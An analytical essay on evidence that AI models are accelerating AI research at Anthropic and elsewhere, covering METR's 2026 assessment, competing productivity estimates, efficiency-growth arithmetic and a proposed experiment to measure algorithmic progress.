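Anthropic's in-house institute tracks how much of the company's AI research its Claude models do. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, reports that Claude led more than 26% of this work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI's published figures show that, among the tenth of its researchers who used AI most, daily spending on internal coding agents rose from about $1,000 at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. That suggests the researchers find the agents useful, but spending doesn't measure how much more they discover.

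In September 2026 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objected to reading Anthropic's chart as a sign of an approaching intelligence explosion. He argues that AI can automate research tasks without automating the research process, and that neither kind of automation necessarily speeds up progress. He cites software engineering as a precedent. AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but they release software only moderately faster, and the benefit to users remains unclear. Narayanan expects people to remain a bottleneck because AI can take over any work that someone can specify as a task, but not the hard-to-specify work between tasks. He also worries that researchers who rely on similar models will converge on similar ideas, slowing the field even as each researcher produces more.

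Arithmetic supports part of this objection. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. But at 90%, the same calculation gives a tenfold speed-up, and the objection then depends on whether the remaining work expands or has to wait for something else, such as computing time.

Measures of researchers' output show larger changes. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Even so, Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents alone have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion. Epoch AI found that contributors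 to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged code requiring very high effort on about 8% of their working days, up from about 2% a year earlier.

Staff also estimate their own speed-up, but people can finish tasks faster without producing much more value. The obvious remedy is a controlled trial that randomly allows or forbids AI on each task. When METR (2026) ran one with software developers, some held back tasks they did not want to risk having to do without AI. If AI helps most on those tasks, the trial would understate AI's effect.

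### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns the overall speed of progress, which Narayanan's objection does not settle. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the terms of the assessment. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The data included scores for unreleased models, which METR did not test itself. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free.

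The main published measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The estimate also depends on which models are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that including Anthropic's newest unreleased models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. Including models from all developers lowers it to 1.4.

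Most of the METR team weighed this alongside evidence it could not publish and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The conclusion covers well-specified tasks, where graders can check the answer, and may not apply to open-ended work.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to code and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

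The cause of the speed-up cannot be determined from the index alone. Epoch AI found a similar speed-up in the public index in 2024, which coincided with the rise of reasoning models. A new way of training models may therefore nearly double the pace without AI doing much of the research. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 would also exaggerate the later increase.

Readers cannot check how METR weighed these explanations because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster. METR lists estimates of algorithmic progress, which takeoff models need, among the things it saw but could not describe.

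Public statements can also differ from private ones. In August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2 and stated that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

### What a doubling would imply about efficiency

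Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Cotra argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up researchers far more. If training compute keeps growing at its old pace, all of the acceleration has to come from better methods. Cotra estimates that efficiency would then have to grow 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before.

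That multiple depends on the old rate of efficiency progress. If efficiency used to triple each year while training compute grew fivefold, effective compute grew fifteenfold. At twice that pace, effective compute would grow 15², or 225-fold, a year. If training compute still grows only fivefold, efficiency must grow 45-fold. On a log scale, that is 3.5 times the old rate, which is above Cotra's range. The table repeats the calculation for other starting rates and for METR's lower estimate of 1.4.

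| Earlier efficiency gain per year | New gain if progress is 1.4 times as fast | New gain if progress is twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 3.7 times | 13 times |
| 3 times | 8.9 times | 45 times |
| 10 times | 48 times | 500 times |

So even an accurate measurement of the acceleration would leave the efficiency rate almost as uncertain as before. A 500-fold yearly gain is hard to believe, which suggests that at least one of these is wrong for Anthropic: the tenfold starting rate, the doubling, or the assumption that the index rises steadily with the logarithm of effective compute.

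Cotra next estimates how much faster researchers must be working. In a simple model where labour and compute for experiments matter equally, the speed of software progress rises with the square root of labour, so making it 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Sustaining that pace takes still more, because faster research uses up easy ideas sooner, and Cotra settles on roughly tenfold. This means each researcher working ten times as fast, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers.

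In informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat, staff put their speed-up at about 12 times. Cotra finds the match with her own figure surprisingly good, but METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. Cotra's figure could easily be several times higher or lower. Cotra also believes that Anthropic has crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" set in its own safety policy. She warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

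Karthik Tadepalli concludes in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) that AI labour accounts for less than half of that acceleration. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training runs, but the compute used for experiments is a separate input. In the model Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour supplies 55% of the speed-up in log points. Applying that share to METR's 80% gives 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion.

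This matters for forecasts of an explosion on fixed hardware, where a company could not keep adding chips for experiments. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. But that finding concerns a company whose stock of chips is growing, and Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis of bottlenecks.

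### What each improvement costs

Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r for language models fell on both sides of 1, and in November 2025 they concluded that the debate rests on shakier data than most people realise. They consider experiments the best way to improve the data. The effect of fixed hardware would be worth testing, since their correction for it is much larger than Davidson and Houlden's. An experimenter could give similar teams of people or AI agents the same training problem but different amounts of compute. If teams with a tenth of the compute found nearly as many improvements, that would suggest Davidson and Houlden's smaller correction is right.

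A July 2026 study by METR takes a related approach and compares what people and AI agents achieve for the same money. Agents usually make quick progress and then stall, so METR measures the budget at which people catch up, called the expenditure horizon. The study used the NanoGPT speedrun, where each 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. At that price, doubling the training speed would take about 70 improvements and $175,000.

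METR spent more than $10,000 running each of six agents, starting from the March 2026 record. Their expenditure horizons were between zero and $3,000, so even the best agents were more cost-effective than people only for roughly the first 1.2% of improvement. Experiments accounted for 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, although METR thinks its set-up wasted some of that compute. The tests did not include people working with AI, which is how companies mostly use it, and METR could not determine whether the agents' developers had trained them on this contest.

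The human data may be more useful to forecasters because they record effort and efficiency gains on the same problem over the same period. Estimates of r for language models usually lack such matched data. METR found that the labour needed for each 1% improvement had stayed roughly constant since January 2025, though it had expected this labour to rise. In Jones's equation, a constant labour requirement means that ideas are not getting harder to find, so the exponent β would be close to zero and r would be very large.

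That would be a remarkable result if it held for frontier training, but the evidence is thin. It comes from interviews with two contributors and a language model's estimates of how long each improvement took, which METR calls very speculative. Contributors to the contest also don't have to wait months for a training run to finish, as frontier researchers do.

### A test designed to measure the rate

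Researchers could measure the efficiency rate better by retraining complete recipes from several years, such as 2019, 2022 and 2025, on the datasets from each of those years. The nine combinations would distinguish gains due to data from gains due to algorithms. They would also show how much the two overlap, which the 2019 to 2025 experiment began to do at small scale.

Before the first run, the organisers would limit how many settings each recipe's team may try and how much compute it may use on trials. Separate teams, each rewarded for getting the best result from its own recipe, would give the old methods a fair chance. Two tuning budgets would be better than one, because AlgoPerf's entries changed rank when its organisers allowed more tuning.

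It is harder to decide how much the team with the 2019 recipe may use what researchers have learned since. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) suggests a rule by defining progress as the extra compute a team would have needed with the older algorithms, given about three months to adapt them to the larger compute budget. The organisers could also run the 2019 recipe tuned with everything known today. The gap between the two results would show how much of the gain came from learning to use old methods properly.

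The compute budgets should span several orders of magnitude, perhaps 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP. The upper end is about 10,000 times the largest run in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, one run of 10²² FLOP costs about $14,000. An LSTM run would cost more because its token-by-token processing leaves much of a modern chip idle. The full set of runs would probably cost millions of dollars, which is small compared with a frontier training budget but large for a university group.

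The organisers would train the old recipe at its largest budget and then find the smaller budget at which the new recipe matches its performance. Both results would lie within the tested range, so nobody would have to extend a curve by eight orders of magnitude. Davidson's proposal for scaled-down models uses the same idea.

They would also choose the tests in advance and report a separate rate for each. The tests should include knowledge questions, programming, some machine-learning research tasks and loss on newly written text. Giving every model the same task-specific training before testing, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did, would reduce the advantage some models get from training data that resembles the test.

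| Source of error | Feature that removes or reduces it |
|---|---|
| Poorly tuned older methods | Equal tuning budgets, with a separate team for each recipe |
| Multiplying gains measured one at a time | Training whole recipes |
| A link between good methods and large budgets | Training every recipe at every budget |
| Lucky runs and unpublished failures | Repeated runs, a plan fixed in advance and publication of every result |
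| Wrong or missing compute figures | Direct measurement, including compute used to generate training data |
| Gains that change with scale | Several budgets, with no extrapolation beyond them |
| Training data that matches the benchmark | Several tests and equal practice |
| Confusing better data with better algorithms | Every recipe trained on every dataset |

Even a well-run test of this kind would miss methods that companies keep secret. The organisers would also have to choose which public recipe represents each year, and a different choice could change the measured rate. Some improvements matter only above 10²² FLOP, including those that keep very large runs from failing.

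Post-training is the most serious omission, because it accounts for much of the difference between the threefold and tenfold estimates. Models of this size may solve too few problems to learn much from reinforcement learning. Testing post-training properly would require larger models and a fixed limit on the length of each model's reasoning.

Companies could fill many of these gaps by running the same test on their old and new recipes. An outside evaluator could check the work and publish only the ratio, which would reveal far less than publishing the recipes. Anthropic's redactions suggest that a company may consider even the ratio too sensitive to release.

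The result would still give only the numerator of r. With research input growing by 0.86 log points a year, an efficiency gain of between twofold and threefold a year puts r between 0.81 and 1.28. Without better data on research input, even a test that precise could not show whether progress would fade or accelerate.
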